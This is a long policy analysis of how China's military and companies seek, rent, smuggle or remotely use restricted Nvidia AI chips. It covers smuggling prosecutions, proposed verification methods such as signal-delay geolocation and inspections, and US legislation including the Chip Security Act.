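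The counts of 97, 540 and 56 don't form a trend, because CSET counted chips in one year of military contracts, WireScreen counted documents over seven years, and C4ADS counted chips at universities over six and a half months. However, researchers found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips in the records from 2020, while more recent notices contain many requests for domestic technology.

### What military units wanted the chips for

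The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 computers, or nodes, at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university that has been on the Entity List since 2015. The university awarded it to Digital China, an IT distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, for 396 million yuan (roughly $55 million). The cluster would have 474 AI chips if each node had one, and 3,792 if each had eight, which is a common design. The price was about 835,000 yuan ($116,000) per node, enough for several chips. Even with 3,792 chips, the cluster would be far too small to train a leading language model from scratch in a reasonable time, but it would be a substantial machine for weapons simulation or for adapting models that others have trained.

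In January 2024, a Beijing unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force requested four servers with A100 chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The unit specified that the servers must support hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

Well-run computer systems don't store passwords themselves. They put each password through a mathematical function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and store the result, called a hash. An attacker who steals the hashes has to guess a password, compute its hash and see whether the two match. Graphics processors are good at this because thousands of units can each test a different guess, and the chips hardly need to communicate. There are about 6.6 quadrillion possible eight-character passwords made from the 95 characters on an English keyboard. An A100 can test around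 50 billion guesses a second against an old, weak function, so it would need about 37 hours to try them all. Four servers with eight chips each would need a little over an hour. (Designers of newer functions make them slow on purpose, and the same attack could then take centuries.)

None of this work involves AI, though John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told the *Times* that the unit might also have planned to train an AI system for hacking. That is possible, but running hashcat is reason enough for a cyber unit to want the servers. The case shows that about 32 chips can be useful to a military buyer, though they would be far too few for a company trying to build a rival to GPT. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023 along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks,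 because an attacker would encounter these brands in Western networks.

The controls did make some of this buying harder. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the main research institutes of the Cyberspace Force, issued several unsuccessful requests for American AI technology and had to repost them in another form. Military buyers in general accepted weaker specifications and used unfamiliar suppliers. Costello estimated that they needed about a year to adapt. Some of the new suppliers had a single employee, and at least one switched from food trading to graphics processors on the day it changed its name. The controls were supposed to cause such delays and leave buyers with worse chips, though one year is not much in a military programme that may run for fifteen.

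### Renting chips inside China

A military unit that can't get a chip may be able to rent time on one. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to Paratera, a listed company that rents out computing power. It was a framework agreement, in which the customer agrees on terms in advance and buys machine-hours as needed, so the force may end up spending less than 20 million yuan. The chips stay in a civilian data centre. The military user sends its program and data over a network, and the data centre runs the job and returns the results. WireScreen points out that this leaves no shipment to stop at a border.

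Paratera also has civilian customers. In September 2024 Huazhong University of Science and Technology rented H800s for two years from a company that Burgiss calls Beijing Parallel Technology, a literal translation of Paratera's Chinese name. Such a company could have bought its H800s or A800s legally in 2023, when ordinary commercial buyers needed no licence and exporters didn't have to give BIS a list of remote users. The conditions attached to H200 licences in January 2026 wouldn't cover those earlier chips, because they apply only to chips exported under those licences.

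*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, describes an earlier request of the same kind, a July 2024 purchase notice for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer for a PLA unit. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core is one of the calculating units in an ordinary processor, and a server might have 64 of them. Ten million core-hours would keep only about 18 such servers busy for a year.

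The clearest prices come from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which trains many of China's weapons engineers and researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found that its management school bought two H200s in October 2026 from a little-known local supplier for 874,700 yuan, or $123,000. At about $61,500 each, the chips cost roughly twice what a large customer would expect to pay. In January the university's cybersecurity school had awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, at about 441,000 yuan per contract, which is close to what the management school paid for one chip.

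That works out to about 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip per hour. At the same rate, the Joint Logistics Support Force's 20 million yuan would pay for roughly 210 H200s running continuously for a year. This gives only a rough idea of the contract's size, because Paratera probably uses other chips and may charge different prices. Still, it suggests that the PLA can rent a useful amount of computing power on a modest budget without buying any hardware.

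The January contracts suggest that chips also reach such users by routes outside the licensing system. Nvidia had not lawfully sold any H200s to China by late February, so unless the suppliers failed to provide what they promised, the university was using chips that somebody had smuggled into China or that were in a data centre abroad. The records contain little information about where the servers were. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found several other institutions with close links to the defence industry or military research that had bought restricted chips or rented access to them.

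Not all of this computing power necessarily went into weapons. A management school is unlikely to design missiles, but one contract for at least 24 A100s covered simulations of structures and fluid flow, which are central to both civilian and military aircraft design. According to The Wire China, only 26% of Northwestern Polytechnical's employed graduates in 2019 worked for defence contractors, though this was the highest share among the seven universities most closely tied to China's defence industry.

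### "Sought" and "acquired"

WireScreen states in the title of its announcement that the PLA has been acquiring American chips, but The New York Times explains that the records WireScreen analysed don't document the final delivery. They include cases in which a supplier agreed to deliver the chips on the military's terms. Costello still told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more careful. In its annual report of November 2026, it wrote that China was "seeking to evade" the controls, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

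Many of the awards probably led to deliveries. According to Baptista, Chinese law requires a public buyer to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before it announces the winner. A military unit that never received its chips would presumably stop signing contracts for them, and suppliers wouldn't keep bidding for work they couldn't do. Sometimes there is outside evidence too. In 2022 the server company Sitonholy won a 780,000 yuan contract to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. The Wire China found no record of whether it delivered, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. American officials may have had other orders in mind, but they evidently thought that Sitonholy could obtain such goods.

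Other evidence suggests that PLA units don't always get the chips they request. The Jiangnan Institute's unsuccessful requests show that units will keep asking for chips they can't get. A company with one employee may win a contract and then fail to find the product, or supply a weaker card. The logistics department's insistence on genuine products suggests that buyers worry about this. A database can also count a request twice if it fails and is reissued, so difficulty in buying chips could make demand look larger than it is. PLA units probably received some restricted chips and failed to receive others, but the records don't show how many of each.

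Because a purchase notice takes almost no effort to publish, it shows only that the military sought a chip, not that it got one. Two hundred requests for A100s are good evidence that military engineers know the chip, have software for it and would like more, whether or not any of the requests were filled.

### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued that the PLA doesn't want to use his company's products. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s Huang Says China’s Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips* (2025) reports that he said in a CNN interview broadcast on 13 July 2025 that Washington didn't need to worry about the PLA using them. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech* reports his reasons. He said that no military wants to build on a rival's technology, because the rival could limit the supply at any time, and that China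 already has plenty of computing capacity, including supercomputers that its own engineers built.

The first part of Huang's argument is strong for some kinds of equipment. An air force that puts a chip into a missile or an aircraft has to be able to replace it for decades, and it would be reckless to depend on an American company for that. Chinese regulators have also warned that Nvidia's chips could pose security risks. But a research laboratory faces much less risk. If Washington cuts off supplies after a server has arrived, the laboratory loses Nvidia's support and perhaps some software updates, but the server keeps working, and by the time it wears out a domestic replacement may be available. The argument also doesn't apply well to rented chips, since a unit that loses access to one provider can send its work to another.

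In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick answered Huang with evidence from thousands of AI-related PLA notices. They identified hundreds between 2023 and 2026 that requested advanced American-designed hardware. One from July 2025 was for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips for a "demonstration and verification system", a term that could cover many uses, including modelling weapons. Others were for H100s, or for systems that run Chinese language models such as DeepSeek's. Most of the requests for American computing power were to buy chips, and only a few were to rent them. The two researchers rightly took these notices as proof that the PLA still wants American chips for military purposes.

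The researchers wrote that the documents didn't allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips, and that many of the notices require domestic technology. The second point gives Huang some support, as does a review of PLA tenders by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, which found rising demand for Huawei's chips. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters confirmed from its own reading of notices and patents that PLA affiliates wanted and used Huawei chips, but it couldn't verify every tender Jamestown had seen or confirm the claimed shift to domestic hardware.

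A requirement for domestic technology may not rule out American chips, however. The WireScreen study found that military units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur. The paperwork would then describe a domestic server, even though the part that did most of the calculation was American. A request for a domestic server therefore doesn't show by itself whether the buyer wanted Chinese chips or Nvidia chips such as the A100.

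Nvidia has since placed more emphasis on the number of chips involved. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested, and that Beijing must therefore rely at least partly on Chinese chips. He added that China had millions of domestic chips to spare. In a statement to The Wire China, the company called it silly to suggest that the PLA "relies on" a few dozen second-hand processors.

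A few dozen chips is clearly too low for what the PLA sought, since one password-cracking request and one H100 server could account for 40, and the defence university's cluster for hundreds or thousands more. Purchase records can't show whether the PLA received more than a few dozen. Rizzo's 100,000 is also the wrong standard for most of the uses in these documents, because cracking passwords, simulating a radar reflection or running a finished language model for a headquarters doesn't require that many chips. He is right that the visible orders couldn't support training a leading model, but the PLA can use models that civilian companies have trained.

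Huang and his critics are partly arguing about different claims. The notices refute the claim that the Chinese military avoids American chips, but not the claim that it could manage without them, which depends on how good the domestic alternatives are and how many the PLA can get. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) concedes that several military uses of AI, particularly recognising objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips. Stricter controls would have little effect on those uses.

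### How small is the visible demand?

American companies asked for permission to send 3.4 million chips to civilian buyers in China, far more than the military orders that researchers can see. WireScreen's study includes 540 records that name a model. If each was for eight chips, enough for one full server, and the defence university's cluster used 3,792, the most it could have, the total is about 8,100 chips over seven years. That is 0.24% of what the companies asked to sell in a few months. The average of eight is a guess, but even with an average of 50, the total would be less than 1%.

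Known military purchases are also small compared with civilian projects. Reuters reviewed more than 150 documents and found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The PLA's largest known contract, at $55 million, is less than 2% of that. The $3 billion overstates spending on chips because it includes buildings, power systems and plans that may never go ahead, but the military's visible share would still be small after any plausible correction.

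Nearly all of China's demand is probably civilian, but the comparison doesn't set an upper limit on military use. The PLA decides what to publish and has good reason to withhold its most sensitive purchases. Outsiders don't know what share of its orders appears on the websites. If the visible orders are half of the total, the PLA sought about 16,000 chips. If they are 1%, it sought about 800,000. The second number is hard to believe because the PLA would have struggled to find that many chips or hide the data centres for them, but the notices don't rule it out.

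The notices also leave out computing that serves the PLA without a military purchase of chips. A defence contractor can buy a server through an ordinary subsidiary, or a unit can order a finished intelligence system from a software company that chooses the hardware. A search for Nvidia products in PLA notices would miss both. But double-counted and failed requests inflate the estimate, so 8,100 isn't a lower limit on what the PLA acquired.

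Many orders may be small because the military's AI projects are still being tested. Bresnick notes that many PLA requests have modest budgets and short deadlines and cover a wide range of uses, and infers that the PLA wants to find out quickly and cheaply what works. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) bases this account on thousands of notices from 2023 and 2024. If some of those trials succeed, the same units will want to equip whole commands, which will require many more chips than they ordered for the tests.

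## Smuggled chips: who receives them and how diversion can be detected

H100s appear in China's military purchase records, but Nvidia has never been generally allowed to sell that chip there, so somebody must have brought them in. Since August 2025, American prosecutors have charged several groups with shipping restricted chips to China. The cases include many details about the sellers but very little about who used the chips.

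### How diversion works

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many go through other companies first. A server builder such as Super Micro or Dell puts the chips into computers, a distributor buys the computers, and a reseller finds the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that there are only a few large distributors but a great many small resellers. Each firm knows its own customer but may know nothing about whom that customer sells to.

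In the schemes that prosecutors describe, an intermediary orders servers and falsely states in the paperwork that it, or a customer in a permitted country, will use them. Another company then forwards the servers to China. For most of the period, exporters did not need a licence to send restricted chips to ordinary buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so the false statement allowed the servers to be shipped without one. The original seller may have believed the paperwork.

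Avellar and Grunewald explain that under American law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they knew that it intended to divert the chips. A company can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs, because they create a duty to ask questions. Foreign resellers are liable too, but American officials need another government's help to arrest them. The Commerce Department has since announced that advanced chips bound for five countries would need a licence, with an exception for American-headquartered firms, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

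### The main prosecutions

Apart from what two defendants in Texas admitted, the entries below are allegations.

| Charges announced | Chips | Alleged scale | Status | Final user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Los Angeles | Restricted Nvidia chips | Exports from October 2022 to July 2025 | Two people charged | Unknown |
| November 2025, Florida and Alabama | A100 and other Nvidia chips | 400 A100s in the first two of four exports | Four people charged | Unknown |
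| December 2025, Texas | H100, H200 | At least $160 million | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged | Unknown; prosecutors mention a Chinese AI company |
| March 2026, New York; expanded December 2026 | H200, B200 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks | One defendant awaits trial; two are at large | Unnamed; some allegedly have military ties |
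| March 2026, plan involving a Thai company | Nvidia chips | Nvidia says it supplied none | Three people charged | None known |
| October 2026, California (Earthmade Computer) | A100, H100, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | More than $300 million | Owner arrested and charged | "The Chinese government", according to an FBI official |

The facts are firmest in the Texas case, where Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling in October 2025. They and others exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and they received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips. Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with related offences.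 Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Both men allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. The department did not name the AI company, which might have wanted the chips for ordinary commercial use.

The New York case is by far the largest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an unnamed company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for itself. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants may have been hurrying because the AI diffusion rule was due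 to require licences for Southeast Asia from 15 May, though BIS did not enforce it. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the chips as H200s and B200s. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the January 2026 rule does not open to China.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, to the case. They also alleged that the defendants had acted partly for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are at large.

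In the Earthmade case, agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer business near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the charges, and Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 under false end-user documents. Lui faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The list of chips comes from Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, and it includes two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090, that are powerful enough to need a licence. (The 5090 went on sale only in January 2025, so some of the alleged conduct must be later than Kovar's dates, or the list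 is wrong.)

Rajaraman and colleagues also describe the Los Angeles case, in which two Chinese nationals living in California allegedly used freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. In the Florida and Alabama case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that four people bought chips through a front company and exported them through Malaysia and Thailand.

### Who received the chips

Prosecutors have not publicly named the final Chinese user in any of the six cases. They don't need to, because the control applies to all of China and the charge is the same whether the chip goes to a video-game studio or a missile laboratory. They have to prove what the defendants knew and did, mostly from records and witnesses outside China. Tracing a server to its final user would take a lot of work and add little to the case.

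Of these cases, the December 2026 indictment comes closest to identifying a military buyer. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). That description could fit a PLA research institute, but it could also fit Tencent, which the Pentagon considers to have such ties. Shao also owns a company that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). This makes a military destination more plausible, but it doesn't establish that any server went to that company.

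In the Earthmade case, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. He didn't say which agency, so he could have meant a ministry, a city's data centre or a weapons laboratory. None of the six cases has a named academic buyer either, although universities appear often in Chinese purchase records.

### What the intermediaries want

The defendants' apparent motive is money. Kovar describes one alleged order in which Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or $281,000 each. If each server held eight chips, that is about $35,000 a chip. Resellers were quoting premiums of around 50% for smuggled H200s early in 2026. A premium of that size would bring in about $140,000 per server, from which the intermediary would have to pay shippers, partners and anyone else involved.

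A reseller makes the same profit whoever the customer is, so it has good reason not to ask who the buyer is. Payments made through other companies can also hide the buyer. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in ten months from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Shipping companies normally charge to move goods rather than buy them, so these two were probably passing on someone else's money.

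Some of the people involved may have motives other than profit. Oreskovic relays a *New York Times* report, based on American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. If that is right, the agency may have directed some purchases, or it may only have monitored a company it found useful.

Smuggling run purely for profit can still supply the PLA. At $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips. Seven years of visible Chinese military purchase records might add up to about 8,100 chips. The comparison is loose because some of Earthmade's alleged shipments were cheaper gaming cards, but one mid-sized smuggling business could evidently handle as many chips as the PLA has openly tried to buy.

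### Why the cases are a biased sample

Investigators are more likely to catch smuggling schemes that use an American company, bank or warehouse, because those schemes leave records that the FBI can obtain. A sale from a Malaysian reseller to a Hong Kong trader may leave no such records. Large schemes also attract more attention than small ones.

Suppose there were 100 smuggling schemes. Ten each moved 10,000 chips to internet companies, and the other 90 each moved 50 chips to military laboratories. If investigators caught five of the big schemes and two of the small ones, about 70% of the schemes in court files would have served internet companies, compared with 10% of all schemes. The big schemes would still account for 96% of all the smuggled chips. Prosecutions could therefore give a tolerable picture of where most smuggled computing power goes, while being a very poor guide to whether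 military laboratories can get what they need.

Publicity may bias the sample the other way, towards cases with a military link, because officials have more reason to announce and emphasise these than a case about a games company.

The cases also become public long after the chips are shipped. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators reconstructed the shipments from payment and shipping records months or years later. Prosecutors charged Lui in late 2026 over conduct mostly from 2023 and 2024, and anyone smuggling Nvidia's newest chips today may not appear in court until 2028.

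### What Nvidia has said

In 2025 Jensen Huang claimed there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, quotes this remark against him. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he "regretfully" believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

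That reply covers only one customer, while the 2025 claim was general. Nvidia also had some reason to doubt Megaspeed. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in some of the boxes.

Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. That claim covers only Nvidia's direct customers and what Nvidia believed about them, so it could be true even if a great deal of smuggling took place. He blamed leaks from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". The New York case gives him some support, because the alleged seller was a server builder whose own co-founder is accused of deceiving its compliance staff, and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip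 Smuggling Case*, Nvidia has also cited the alleged plan involving a Thai company as proof that its checks work, since the would-be buyers got no chips from it. But Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or ends up in Shenzhen, so its assurances are a poor substitute for outside checks.

### Checking buyers, papers and buildings

Export controls depend on officials knowing where a chip goes after it is sold, but the rules give them no way to find out (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that the government or industry could introduce within about a year.

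Customer verification comes first, because it can stop a sale before the chip leaves. The exporter checks who owns the buyer, whether it has links to restricted organisations, and whether the order makes sense for its business. These checks should have raised questions about Janford Realtor, the Tampa company in the Florida case, which allegedly bought A100s and never took part in a property deal. They are much less useful against a company that does operate data centres, and they cannot show whether the buyer later resells the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of customer verification as medium.

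Auditors can trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a low rating because smugglers can forge these documents, and most of the alleged schemes rely on false ones.

Physical inspections are more effective but expensive, and they can be fooled. The defendants in the New York case allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had gone to China, first for the manufacturer's audit and later for a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the machines run and look for tampered labels. Inspectors can also verify a powered-on chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, which a replica lacks. BIS has too few staff to visit every site, though. Video inspections would cost less, but an operator could try to replace the camera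 feed with an AI-generated one.

Resale reporting would help BIS track chips after their first sale. Each owner would tell BIS when a chip changed hands, and BIS would keep a register of serial numbers and owners. BIS could then spot two companies claiming the same chip. A dishonest owner could still report nothing, and many resales happen abroad, where BIS would need foreign companies and governments to cooperate.

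With a register, BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy. If an operator had secretly sent 10% of its chips to China, 30 random requests would have about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% were missing, the chance would fall to 26%. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

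Insiders may notice diversion that inspectors miss. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The programme would give a warehouse worker who sees replicas arriving a financial reason to report them.

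### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip's response time can also show roughly where it is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time between sending and reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the greatest possible distance is

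distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away (200 kilometres per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2). It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

If the landmark is in Singapore, this is enough to rule out mainland China. Even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a signal would need almost 20 milliseconds to get there and back. A landmark in Bangkok would need a faster reply, within about 8 milliseconds, because the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only a little over 800 kilometres away. Wherever the landmark is, a slow reply proves very little, since network congestion can also delay the reply from a chip that has not been diverted.

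That variation creates the main weakness. If honest replies take between 4 and 10 milliseconds, the checker has to accept 10, and somebody with an unusually fast connection can hide extra distance in the spare 6. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each spare millisecond hides about 100 kilometres, so 6 would hide about 600. They propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package to make the timing more regular. Nobody has built such a chip, but in their simulations the radio cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the checker rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away.

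The simpler version is cheap by the estimates Avellar and Grunewald cite, which are under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. The higher annual figure is about the price of 44 of the servers Lui allegedly ordered. Researchers have already made a basic version work on H100s.

Nvidia has developed its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help to detect smuggling. But the data-centre operator chooses whether to install it and, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, can also switch it off. Delay checks don't work during shipping, when much of the alleged diversion took place, because a crated chip can't respond to a signal. If chips were required to report soon after delivery, though, a prolonged failure to report would be a reason to investigate. Location checks also wouldn't catch a Chinese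 company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some of these checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. It would also require chipmakers to report suspected diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

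The bill lets the department choose the mechanism. Options include location signals and periodic inspections, and inspections would also work for data centres that are not connected to the internet. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the New York case make this worry reasonable. If the department chose only scheduled inspections, it could meet the requirement without making smuggling much harder. The requirement would also do little about chips already in China, because it applies only to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect.

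The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account, but its work on Fleet Intelligence suggests that it could implement the basic method.

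Negotiators included the act in the annual defence bill, whose text they released on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's Swedish report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) says the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for final votes. The new controls were not yet law as of 9 December, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

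## Chips that Chinese firms own or rent abroad

Engineers at a Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data centre from their desks in China, so the company doesn't have to smuggle the servers into the country. Much of this remote use was legal for most of the period since 2022.

### Who owns the chips

A Chinese company can set up a foreign subsidiary that buys and operates the chips. It can find a foreign company to buy the chips and rent it a whole cluster. Or it can buy computing time from a cloud service, which shares its chips among many customers and charges by the hour.

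Until November 2026 the American rules depended mainly on who was buying the chips. From 17 November 2023, when the October 2023 rule took effect, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was in Kuala Lumpur. Renting chips over a network was treated differently because of a BIS opinion from January 2009, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, said that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its export regulations. The customer sends in data and gets back results, and no controlled goods change hands.

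| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Licence before 19 November 2026 | Licence since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary buys chips | The Chinese firm | Needed from 17 November 2023, though some exporters doubted this after May 2025 | Needed |
| A foreign company buys chips and rents a cluster to a Chinese firm | The foreign company | Generally not needed in countries such as Malaysia | Needed if the Chinese use exceeds a set amount of computing power |
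| A cloud service sells computing time to a Chinese firm | The cloud company | Generally not needed in countries such as Malaysia | Needed above the same amount |

It is unclear whether the 2023 requirement covers a cluster with a single Chinese tenant. The requirement applies to chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company, and one could argue that a cluster bought to serve one Chinese customer is for that customer. Morrison Foerster says that BIS, in its November 2026 rule, made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. BIS may therefore object to some deals that operators' lawyers had considered safe.

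### The gap between May 2025 and May 2026

The doubt about subsidiaries arose because the AI diffusion rule had made the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips part of a new worldwide licence requirement. Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

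The section that had contained the license requirement since 2023 no longer covered these chips, and the new section appeared to be suspended. This made it unclear whether a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary still required a license.

In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that a licence had been required all along. It reasoned that the headquarters requirement predated the diffusion rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule's new requirements did not affect it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as resolving an ambiguity. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) also treats the requirement as fully in force. BIS's reading is the more natural one, since its 2025 announcement was about the diffusion rule's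 additions. But BIS left exporters to interpret the announcement themselves for more than a year, while Nvidia's newest chips were selling fast.

If BIS is right, an unlicensed sale to a Chinese subsidiary during those twelve months broke the law, and the guidance directs exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. The guidance could prevent further purchases, but it did not take back the chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already bought. BIS said that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

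### How much computing power is abroad

Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and how many chips had moved this way. BIS gave no number in its guidance. It may not have one, because it would have learned of these sales from licence applications, and exporters who believe they don't need a licence don't apply.

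Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives a rough idea of how much Chinese firms depend on overseas computing power. It usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

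That forecast suggests that at least half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. If computing takes up the whole six months, and losing the foreign chips would double the interval, then those chips supply half the computing power. If three of the six months go on tasks that more chips wouldn't speed up, such as choosing a design, then losing the foreign chips would stretch the computing from three months to nine, which means they supply two-thirds. The foreign share would be higher still if Moonshot expects to replace some of the lost chips with domestic ones.

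This estimate covers one company and is based on a forecast by anonymous sources, who may have reason to exaggerate the harm. The forecast also doesn't describe what the November 2026 rule will do, because the rule allows some renting without a licence and lets companies apply to rent more.

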